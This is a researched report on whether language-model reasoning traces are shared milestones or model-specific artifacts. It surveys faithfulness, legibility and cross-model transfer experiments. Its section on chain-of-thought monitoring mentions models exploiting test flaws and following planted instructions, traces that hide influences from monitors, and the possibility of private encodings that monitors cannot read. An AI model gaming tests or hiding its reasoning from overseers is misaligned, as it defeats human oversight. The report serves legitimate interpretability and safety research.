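# Are the reasoning traces of language models shared milestones or model-specific artifacts?

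## What is a reasoning trace, and why does it matter who can use it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, are trained to write a long trace before they answer. Writing a trace lets models solve many problems in mathematics, programming and logic that they would otherwise get wrong. Researchers disagree about whether another model or a person can also use the trace.

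### One token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the network takes in the question and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and a reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred passes.

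Nearly all current models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the same position in the text and at earlier positions, so information moves only upward within a pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that it can travel at most L steps in a network with L layers. A longer question adds positions to process but doesn't raise this limit. If a problem requires a series of steps that each depend on the one before, a long enough version will need more steps than one pass allows.

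A model can get around this by writing something down. A number produced by the top layer in one pass becomes a token, which the next pass takes in at the bottom, so all L layers can work on it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, describes the trace as working memory because it is the only way information gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

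Theorists have studied how much intermediate steps can help. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a fairly small class named TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of constant depth can handle. It shows that the benefit is small if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but much larger on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), T written steps are enough, in principle, for any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve.

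Small experiments show that models use the trace as memory. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to multiply large numbers by writing out each digit's product and carry. They then overwrote single values in the trace. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model went on to write 59471 instead of the correct 59451, as the false carry implies. When multiplying by 1, however, the model often copied the other number and ignored the digits it had written. He and colleagues tested larger models on harder problems by deleting the trace before the answer. Open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

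None of this requires the text to be readable. The theorems of He and colleagues hold for any trace, whether or not it means anything to people, and Zhu and colleagues got almost the same accuracy on multiplication when they replaced the written digits at each step with a single numerical vector. So the architecture explains why a model needs to write, but not whether another reader could use what it writes.

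### A small example

Here is an invented problem. Mara paid 132 dollars for a coat and a pair of gloves. The gloves cost 12 dollars, and the coat was on sale at 20% off. What did the coat cost before the sale? A trace for it might run like this:

> The gloves were 12, so the coat cost 132 − 12 = 120 in the sale. 20% of 120 is 24, so before the sale it was 120 + 24 = 144. Wait, let me test that. 20% of 144 is 28.80, and 144 − 28.80 = 115.20, not 120. The discount comes off the old price, so 120 is 80% of it. 120 / 0.8 = 150. Check: 20% of 150 is 30, 150 − 30 = 120, plus 12 for the gloves makes 132. Good.

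The model would then give its answer, 150 dollars. The opening subtraction is a useful step because everything later depends on the 120. The 144 is a false start. The last line is a check, which rules out another slip but adds no new result. Someone who started reading at "120 is 80% of it" could finish the problem without seeing the rest.

Real traces are longer and usually messier. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, they range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

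### From worked examples to rewards

The idea is older than reasoning models. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" and found large gains on tasks from long addition to working out what a computer program does. Weeks later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without further training. They put eight examples with written-out steps before the question, and the model wrote out its own steps. One test question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only the answers, but after seeing examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

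On GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tried. Models of the time with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than they did without them. Wei and colleagues also hoped, as others have since, that the chain offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they noted that fully explaining the computation behind an answer was still an open question.

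A prompted chain imitates examples that people wrote. Reasoning models instead learn to produce traces through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a simple version of this method, used for a first model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes sixteen attempts, each with a trace and an answer in separate marked fields. A program checks the answer by comparing it with the known result or, for code, by running tests. The reward has two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the trace and the answer in the right fields, and neither depends on the quality of the steps in the trace. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and adjusts the network to make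 the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in them.

The adjustment applies to the whole attempt. If the coat problem had come up in training, the trace above would have earned its full reward for ending at 150, and the detour through 144 would have become more likely along with the steps that led to the answer. Such rewards therefore don't guarantee that a trace is correct, as Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position*. Korbak and colleagues compare such traces with a network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. They see this as an advantage, because a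 trace that nobody grades may contain things that a graded answer would leave out, whereas a prompted chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

But developers sometimes shape the trace directly. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for the released R1 model DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, among other changes. The reward slightly reduced performance.

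### Raw traces and summaries

Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see its trace. When o1 came out, Willison found it odd, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that customers paid for reasoning tokens that did not appear in the response. OpenAI still does not expose the raw tokens but supplies a summary on request, according to a version of its documentation that covers GPT-5.5. The hosting company Vercel also documents reasoning summaries for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic tells developers that the "thinking" text its Claude models return is always a summary, and that the raw chain of thought is included only in encrypted form. Anthropic says in its documentation page *extended thinking* that it does this to prevent misuse. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but customers who want the full trace from Claude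 4 models have to ask their account team.

A summary of a trace is a separate text written for the user. It may reflect the underlying tokens well or badly, and the user cannot tell which. OpenAI's sample summary, for a request to name the capital of France, is four first-person sentences about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm. Kambhampati and colleagues, who object to calling even the raw text "thinking", also distinguish it from such summaries, which they treat as explanations after the fact. Here, "trace" always means the raw text.

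Raw traces today come mainly from open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. Whoever runs the network sees every token it produces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers what to do with the raw traces and notes that the company's hosted models will not show theirs for now.

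Researchers outside the large companies can analyze, alter and share only the traces they can get, and those come mostly from open models much weaker than the best commercial ones. For instance, the reasoning models in He and colleagues' deletion experiment on mathematics had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Findings from such models may not apply to the most capable ones.

### What depends on the answer

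Part of the interest is scientific. If models surpass people in parts of mathematics or science, their traces might contain new ideas, and a person who could follow a trace would learn more from it than from the answer alone. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) start from this hope and note that it depends on the trace capturing patterns in the problem rather than quirks of the model that solved it. A reader who studied the quirks would learn nothing useful, or something false.

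Safety researchers have a more pressing use for traces. A monitor, usually an automated one, reads what a model writes before it acts and flags signs of trouble. This has worked in practice, because models that exploited a flaw in a test or followed a planted instruction have often written this in their traces, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that a transformer must use the trace as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second describes how present models behave, and Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could in principle use its tokens with meanings that no one else can decode. The monitor has typically been another, less capable language model, so this kind of oversight needs text that a different and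 weaker model can read.

Developers also want to reuse reasoning. DeepSeek used its large model to train several smaller ones, which then reasoned better than the models they started from. OpenAI advises developers whose systems call outside tools to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Some customers receive that reasoning only in encrypted form, which they can return to OpenAI but can't use with anyone else's model. A system built from several models would save a great deal of work if one model could continue another's unfinished trace. If the second model can't use the text, passing it on wastes time and may cause mistakes.

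On one view, a trace records progress on the problem in terms that other solvers can understand and continue from, which makes its steps shared milestones. The opposite view is that a trace is a model-specific artifact, text that only looks like an explanation and mainly helps the model that wrote it.

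## What would make a trace a shared milestone?

The two views differ on whether people can read a trace, whether it helps other solvers get further, whether the model's answer depends on it, and whether it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Researchers call the first property legibility and the last faithfulness. A trace can have one of these properties and lack another, so evidence for one doesn't establish the rest.

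### Four properties that come apart

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 by asking whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the text. Confused reasoning and dead ends do not lower the score. A separate score, coverage, depends on whether the trace contains every step that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. Suppose a trace for the coat problem read: "Shops often discount coats. This discount was 20%. Sale prices are lower than normal prices." The trace would be perfectly legible but almost no help in reaching the answer. A full solution in a language the user doesn't know would be illegible to that user but could still get full marks for coverage, because it would contain every step.

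Emmons and colleagues had a Gemini model apply both scores to correct answers from five reasoning models. Average legibility was above 97% of the maximum for all five. Readable text is consistent with both views of traces, so scores like these don't favor either view.

A trace can also help others even if the model that wrote it didn't need it. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. The model may compute the answer "no" in its first forward pass and only then write that 91 = 7 × 13. That line is a complete proof that anyone can check, but the model would have given the same answer without it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls such text rationalization, as opposed to computation. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that researchers can sometimes decode a model's answer before its reasoning begins, which suggests that this does happen.

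Conversely, a model may need text that is useless to everyone else. Some models do better on certain tasks if they first write filler, such as a row of dots. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites this as a sign that part of the benefit of a trace may come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words. A model that kept its intermediate results in a private code would also need text that nobody else could use, though that text would have meaning for the model.

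A trace can also be unfaithful even when the model needs it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied this on a hard medical-diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted a trace as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer directly. They then compared the model's success rate with and without a given fact about the patient, such as the patient's sex. If, hypothetically, the rate fell from 50% to 40% without the fact, then the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the study, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers with a necessary trace, and the traces almost never acknowledged this influence. However, the method gives a rate for a whole batch of answers and can't show which individual traces omitted an influence.

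Such omissions are possible because a model may need its trace for a different part of the task. It might convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then account for the patient's age within a single forward pass, leaving no text about it. Bürger and colleagues distinguish several levels of need. At level 0, the model may not need the trace. At level 1 it needs the trace to reach the answer, and at level 2 it also needs the trace to process the factor a monitor is looking for. At level 3 it must devote some number of consecutive passes mainly to that factor. They found unreported influences at levels 0, 1 and 2, and they expect traces to become dependable only at level 3, with enough passes.

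Some researchers argue that on hard tasks the written steps are themselves the computation, so there is no hidden process to which the trace could be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes this view without adopting it. The patient's sex influenced the answer but was missing from the trace, which suggests that the view is at most half right, since a model can do part of its computation in the written steps and part outside them.

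Finally, a trace can be faithful and still useless to others. If a model picks one of four options at random and writes that it guessed, Emmons and colleagues give the trace the highest score for coverage because there was no other reasoning to report, but another solver would learn nothing about the problem from it.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

Readers easily mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call convincing explanations plausible and warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. A system trained to imitate human explanations will produce plausible text, but that text may not reflect how the system reached its output. They imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give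 the judge, who would believe it showed how the model reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly led it to each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. Similarly, if a trace helps another model, that is no evidence that the trace is faithful.

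They add that people can't measure faithfulness by judging explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

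It is easier to measure whether a trace helps a solver, because the solver either reaches the right answer or doesn't.

### Value and advantage

The standard measures of such help come from reinforcement learning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply them to reasoning traces. They divide a trace into steps. The state *s* before any step is the question together with everything the model has written so far. If a program restarts the model from *s* many times, sampling will produce different continuations. The value V(*s*) is the chance that a continuation from *s* reaches a given answer. Q(*s*, *a*) is the same chance once the model has also written the step *a*. The advantage of the step is the difference between them:

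A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

The "given answer" can be either the correct answer or the one the model originally gave. The original answer is better for explaining a model's behavior, including its mistakes, but progress on a problem has to be measured against the correct answer.

In the coat problem, let *s* end with "the coat cost 132 − 12 = 120 in the sale". Suppose that 30 of 50 continuations from there reach the correct price of 150 dollars, so V(*s*) is 0.60. If the model next writes "20% of 120 is 24", perhaps only 15 of 50 continuations reach that price. Q is then 0.30, and the false start has an advantage of −0.30. These figures are invented. With 50 real continuations, an estimate near one half would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates would have a standard error of about 0.10. Detecting small advantages would therefore require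 many more samples.

Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of the next state, so the advantages along a trace add up to its final value minus its initial value. For a trace that ends in the correct answer, the total is 1 − V(*x*), where *x* is the question alone. If the model already had a 95% chance of solving the problem, the advantages of all the steps add up to only 0.05.

Both value and advantage are specific to one model. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) expresses a model's probability of giving an answer as a sum over all the traces it might write. Each trace contributes its probability multiplied by the probability of the answer given that trace. A different model has different probabilities at every point, so the same prefix has a different value for it. Du and colleagues note that some earlier work had one model complete another's partial traces,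 assuming that a prefix has the same value for both models, which it need not. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that the usefulness of a prefix depends on the form of the answer, the ability of the model that receives it, and whether that model can reason further or must answer immediately.

### A test across models

Advantage is measured for one model at a time, so comparing it across models can show whether a step's usefulness is specific to one of them. The provider is the model that wrote a trace, and a receiver is any other model that continues from it. A researcher could measure the advantage of the same step, after the same prefix, for the provider and each receiver. A step is a shared milestone if it clearly raises the chance of a correct answer for many different models. This test was devised for this report and is not an established measure.

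The table gives a worked example with invented numbers for one provider and one receiver. The prefix again ends at "120 in the sale", and the next step is either "The discount comes off the old price, so 120 is 80% of it" or "Wait, percentages".

| | V(*s*) | Q after "120 is 80% of it" | Advantage | Q after "Wait, percentages" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.60 | 0.96 | +0.36 | 0.84 | +0.24 |
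| Receiver | 0.40 | 0.86 | +0.46 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The sentence about 80% helps both models, which makes it a candidate for a shared milestone, although two models are too few to count as "many". "Wait, percentages" looks natural but helps only the provider, so on these numbers it is a model-specific artifact. Perhaps the provider's training rewarded attempts in which it wrote that phrase and then worked slowly, while the receiver has no such habit.

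A step that helps another model may still not be a shared milestone. The step "so the old price was 150" would help any model that can copy the answer from it, a problem known as answer leakage. A step might also work as a learned addition to the prompt, which improves the next model's performance whatever the words mean. A useful step can also be false. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer.

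Setlur and colleagues come closest to the test proposed here, though for another purpose. To reward a model during training for each step that made progress, they measured progress by the step's advantage for a second model, the "prover". The choice of prover mattered a great deal. Nearly every step has an advantage close to zero if the prover is so weak that it fails whatever steps it receives, or so strong that it always succeeds.

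One kind of prover in their experiments is the original model with K attempts at each problem and a checker that picks out a correct attempt if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^K. Suppose a step raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.3. With one attempt, the step's advantage is 0.20. With four attempts, the chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, an advantage of 0.42. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, an advantage of only about 0.03. Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search for solutions, and K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. A model with 27 billion parameters got more help from a prover with 9 billion than from one its own size.

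The milestone test needs receivers that solve the problem only some of the time. A receiver that always solves the coat problem would give both steps in the table an advantage of zero.

### Necessary steps with no advantage

The same effect causes the test's main weakness. Du and colleagues give the example of a Boolean expression, a formula made up of true and false values. To show that (true OR false) AND (NOT false) is true, for instance, a solver has to establish that each bracket is true. A capable model will do this from any point in its trace, so its chance of success is practically 1 both before and after it writes down the value of the first bracket. The step therefore has an advantage of zero, even though it is logically necessary and the model might well have given the wrong answer if it had written "false" there.

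The advantage is zero because V(*s*) already includes all the continuations in which the model works out the bracket for itself. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since they want to know which steps changed a model's prospects, but it is a problem for the milestone test. The steps that every competent solver would take are the most widely shared in the ordinary sense, yet competent receivers gain nothing from them. A clearly positive advantage for many models is therefore evidence that a step is a shared milestone, but an advantage of zero is not evidence against it. Using weaker receivers or harder problems reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it.

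Another measure is counterfactual necessity, or how much the final answer would change if the model wrote something else in place of the step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimate it by resampling. They generate 100 continuations that include a given sentence and 100 from the point just before it. From the second group, they keep only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, as judged by a numerical comparison of the sentences. They then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the final answers differ between the two sets.

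In 20 traces from a model with 14 billion parameters, this measure gave calculations less importance than sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a calculation may be necessary for an answer and yet follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. So their method doesn't fully capture logical necessity either. When the model nearly always writes the same step, as in the Boolean example, there are few different sentences to compare it with, which Du and colleagues say makes the estimate unreliable. They add that the divergence reflects any change in the answers, whether towards the correct one, away from it, or from one irrelevant answer to another.

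Reasoning models also tend to restore an idea a few sentences after researchers remove it, according to *Thought Branches* (2025), so removing it once makes it look less important than it is. The paper proposes comparing the original only with continuations in which the idea never returns.

A researcher could also measure counterfactual necessity across several models by replacing "true" with "false" after the first bracket and counting how many receivers then fail. This test would detect the Boolean step, but the result would be ambiguous, because a receiver that uses the text could follow the false value to a wrong answer even if it didn't need the step.

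### A trace as computational state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the trace does for the model that writes it. It asks the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. The board would fill with whatever helps in the next interval, possibly in abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else, and much of the mental work would never be written down.

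They argue that a trace is also computational state, the stored information from which a process continues. Like the working memory that Korbak and colleagues describe, it is the only information carried from one forward pass to the next. Programs cache earlier calculations to save time, but they could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

Levy and colleagues' main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The next number is the first times the last, plus the second times the second-to-last, and so on, which gives 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs all the earlier numbers to compute the next. Few people would call the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of 42, and they see no reason to treat a language model's intermediate tokens differently.

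They draw several conclusions about traces, and not all of them count against use by other solvers. One is that state contains what the process needs next, not a record of what has already happened. This is a reason to doubt that a trace is faithful, but a second solver doesn't need the history. Anyone who knows the rule can continue from 14 and get 42, no matter how the program found the earlier numbers.

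State is also partial. The list leaves out the multiplications and the rule itself, so someone who doesn't know the rule can do little with it. But readers other than the author may know the rule, and they could continue from the trace.

Levy and colleagues further argue that a model uses its trace as separate snapshots. Each forward pass takes in one prefix and produces one token, whereas a person reads the trace as a continuous story and may misjudge what a sentence does at its point in the trace. This difference is no obstacle for another language model, which would also process the trace one prefix at a time. People may misread the story and still make good use of a correct subtraction in it.

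The last point, that state exists for its creator's use, is the only one that could prevent other readers from using a trace. Levy and colleagues imagine a second program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 before each calculation. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well as the first. A reader who applied the rule to the first five numbers at face value would get 1,002 instead of 52. They suggest that words could also hide a code, so "I need to reconsider this approach" might mean something unrelated to reconsidering.

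But others may still be able to read what a model writes for itself. The program that uses ordinary numbers also writes only for itself, and anyone can read its list. The example shows that a private code is possible, but not whether language models use one. Levy and colleagues leave that question open. They think real encodings are likely far more intricate than adding 10, but they also give a reason for doubt. Models first learn from huge amounts of human text, which may bias them toward using words in their normal senses and make an elaborate code hard to maintain.

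They are also unsure whether a trace could ever be both good state and a faithful explanation. The same tokens would have to supply what the next step needs and describe the computation, and the tokens most useful for the next step may describe the computation poorly. A shared milestone only has to contain something that others can use in their next step.

### Leading a new reader to the conclusion

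Pal and colleagues judge a trace by whether it leads another person or model to the conclusion that its author intended. They distinguish this from plausibility, since people need not like the trace, and from faithfulness, since the trace need not match the author's internal process. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an older, similar test in which people see only a model's input and an explanation, and try to predict the model's decision.

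Levy et al. and Pal et al. can both be right about the same trace. The list of Catalan numbers serves as state for the program that writes it, and it also leads a reader who knows the rule to 42. The version with 10 added works equally well as state but is a bad explanation. The two groups disagree about method. Levy et al. want researchers to decode how a model uses its tokens rather than rely on the tokens' ordinary meaning, whereas Pal et al. think it is worth finding out what the text conveys to others as it stands.

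Their criterion rewards agreement, whereas a milestone has to bring solvers closer to the truth. A trace that leads five models to the same wrong number would meet their criterion, and in their experiments shared traces did lead models to agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Pal and colleagues also caution that an explanation that works for models may not work for people, because models may share a bias towards it. The milestone test has the same limitation. "Wait, percentages" might help ten models that learned from similar traces and still mean nothing to a person working on the same problem. A positive result would be more convincing if the receivers had different training, but only an experiment with people can show that a step helps people.

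## Can one model work from another model's trace?

One direct test is to give one model's trace to a second model and see whether the second model's answers change. Researchers have tried this with whole traces, traces cut off partway, and traces that two models took turns writing. The second model's answers usually change, but it is harder to establish why. It may have copied the answer, built on the other model's reasoning, or solved a problem it could have solved alone.

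### Models that share a trace tend to agree

Pal and colleagues gave complete traces to five open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, where a model computes a clinical value from a patient note, and 100 from Instruction Induction, where a model states the rule that connects five pairs of inputs and outputs. For each question, they inserted the model's own trace, another model's trace, or an empty trace where the model's reasoning would normally go, and then had the model answer. To prevent models from copying the answer from a trace, they had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence that stated it and keep the rest word for word.

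On MedCalc-Bench, two models gave the same answer 25% of the time in the baseline and up to 66% of the time when they had the same trace. On Instruction Induction, agreement rose from 54% to 62%, measured by how similar the answers were rather than by exact match.

The MedCalc-Bench figure is high even compared with how often a single model agrees with itself. Pal and colleagues also ran each model twice, once taking the most likely token at every step and once sampling at random, and the two runs agreed only 20% to about 50% of the time. Different models given the same trace therefore agreed more often than one model did across two traces of its own. Much of what determines the answer must be in the text, and models from different developers must interpret it in similar ways. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that traces are mostly private code.

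But much of this agreement was on wrong answers. No shared trace gave the five models an average accuracy above 41% on MedCalc-Bench, so on average two models could both be right on at most 41% of questions. They agreed on 66%, so on at least 25% of questions, more than a third of the agreement, they gave the same wrong answer. Some of the benchmark's reference answers were later corrected, and the pattern of agreement held on the corrected version.

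Pairs of models also agreed more often when one of them had written the trace than when neither had. This could mean that a model reads its own traces differently, or just that it tends to give the same answer even without the trace.

Pal and colleagues tried to make traces less dependent on any one model by having several models write them together. Two models each propose three continuations of up to 15 tokens, and a third picks the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one it predicts best. This repeats until the reasoning ends. These traces produced the most agreement but didn't clearly improve accuracy, which averaged 38% to 40% on MedCalc-Bench, compared with 37% to 39% for traces from the three strongest single models. The models that wrote and selected the continuations were also among the receivers, so the test doesn't show how well a jointly written trace would work for a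 model that had no part in producing it.

People seemed to prefer the traces that made models agree. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated traces for ten MedCalc-Bench problems on how clear they were, how easy they were to follow, and how confident the researchers were that they had understood them. Kinds of trace that produced more agreement got higher ratings. Ratings also rose with accuracy, but less clearly. However, the study compared only four kinds of trace, so each correlation rests on four points. The participants also didn't have to use the traces to solve the problems, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so.

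Readers rated the traces of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B about 1.2 points lower for clarity, on a five-point scale, than those of DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Yet the two models' traces were about equally good at leading other models to correct answers, so traces that people find less clear can still be useful to models.

Reinforcement learning also increased agreement. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench and gave the five receivers traces from before and after the training. With no trace, the receivers agreed 25% of the time. Traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lowered agreement to 11% before training and raised it to 39% after, but accuracy was about 30% with both sets of traces. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training raised the receivers' agreement from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%.

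The difference may come from how much each provider learned. The DeepSeek model's own accuracy rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, while the Llama model's rose from 0.12 to 0.45. Training can apparently make a trace push other models more strongly towards one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. This evidence comes from two small models on one benchmark, so it's unclear how general the effect is.

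### A good provider matters more than a related one

If traces contain shared milestones, a strong model's trace should help a weak model. This happened on MedCalc-Bench. The smallest receiver, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, got 10% right with an empty trace and between 26% and 34% with traces from the three strongest models. OpenThinker-7B rose from 18% to between 37% and 44%.

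Traces from weak models also lowered accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of questions right with an empty trace, 24% with the small Nemotron model's trace, and 26% with OpenThinker's. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so drops this large are unlikely to be chance. GPT-OSS-20B therefore followed the weaker models' reasoning even though it did better without any.

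The strong models gained little from any model's traces, including their own. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own trace, slightly less than with none. MedCalc-Bench is therefore a poor test of whether a strong model can use another model's trace.

Some researchers have argued that it also matters whether the two models are related. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model start a solution and another finish it. Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B started the solutions, and the smaller Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B finished them. All four are ordinary chat models that reason step by step when asked, not reasoning models. The researchers tested them on the 5,000 competition-style mathematics problems in the MATH test set.

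They cut each solution at 25%, 50% and 75% of its cumulative log-probability. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the provider gave it, so a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the total, while an unlikely one adds a lot. The 25% cut falls where the running total reaches a quarter of its final value, which may be well before or after a quarter of the text.

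Lu and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that it matters decisively whether the two models come from the same family. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Receiver | Alone | Provider | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1B | 36.28 | Gemma-4B | 41.76 | 49.86 | 55.26 |
| Gemma-1B | 36.28 | Llama-70B | 36.16 | 38.50 | 41.98 |
| Llama-8B | 47.76 | Gemma-4B | 43.60 | 53.24 | 63.80 |
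| Llama-8B | 47.76 | Llama-70B | 42.18 | 46.26 | 50.06 |

Llama-8B did worse with either of the first two prefixes from Llama-70B than it did alone. It did better with prefixes from the larger Gemma model than with Llama-70B's at every cut, and by almost 14 points at the last one. Gemma-1B also did better with the larger Gemma model's prefixes. Both receivers thus did better with the provider that solved more problems by itself (68.06%, against 60.80% for Llama-70B).

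A smaller family effect might still be present, in which case Gemma's prefixes should have a bigger lead over Llama's when the receiver is also a Gemma model. At the 25% cut, the lead was 5.6 points for Gemma-1B and 1.4 for Llama-8B. At 50%, it was 11.4 and 7.0. At 75%, it was 13.3 and 13.7, so the gap between receivers had disappeared. The gap of about four points at the earlier cuts is worth following up, but it comes from one attempt per problem and only two families.

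Lu and colleagues rely partly on a measure they call normalized relative gain, but the values they report don't follow from their formula. For Gemma-1B with the first Gemma-4B prefix, they report a gain of 0.37. The formula compares the accuracy of the combined solution with that of the provider alone, which gives (41.76 − 68.06) / 68.06, or about −0.39. Comparing it with the accuracy of the receiver alone gives +0.15.

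*CoT-X* (2025) reports a clearer family effect among eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Traces worked best between members of the same family, which the paper attributes to more compatible formats. Transfer between the families also worked, but DeepSeek-R1's traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3's traces helped DeepSeek-R1 models. If only compatibility mattered, transfer should have worked about equally well in both directions. Family is a loose category here, since several of the smaller models released under the DeepSeek-R1 name are Qwen networks that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

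The largest comparison of providers suggests that some models write more useful traces for almost every receiver. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. It gave increasingly long prefixes of correct traces to two weak models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and let each continue for up to 1,024 tokens. A provider's score was the receivers' average accuracy over all prefix lengths.

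The 12 providers ranked in nearly the same order for both receivers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The rankings were similar for stronger receivers, including reasoning models and models from the providers' own families, on a subset of the problems. If a trace's usefulness depended mainly on a match between two particular models, the order should have differed between receivers. The ranking also stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues counted only prefixes that did not yet contain the correct answer, and when they adjusted for trace length.

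The most accurate models did not always produce the most useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models but came eleventh for the usefulness of its traces. Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the third-highest accuracy and came first and third for usefulness, so Roytburg and colleagues go too far when they say that the highest-performing models rank lowest.

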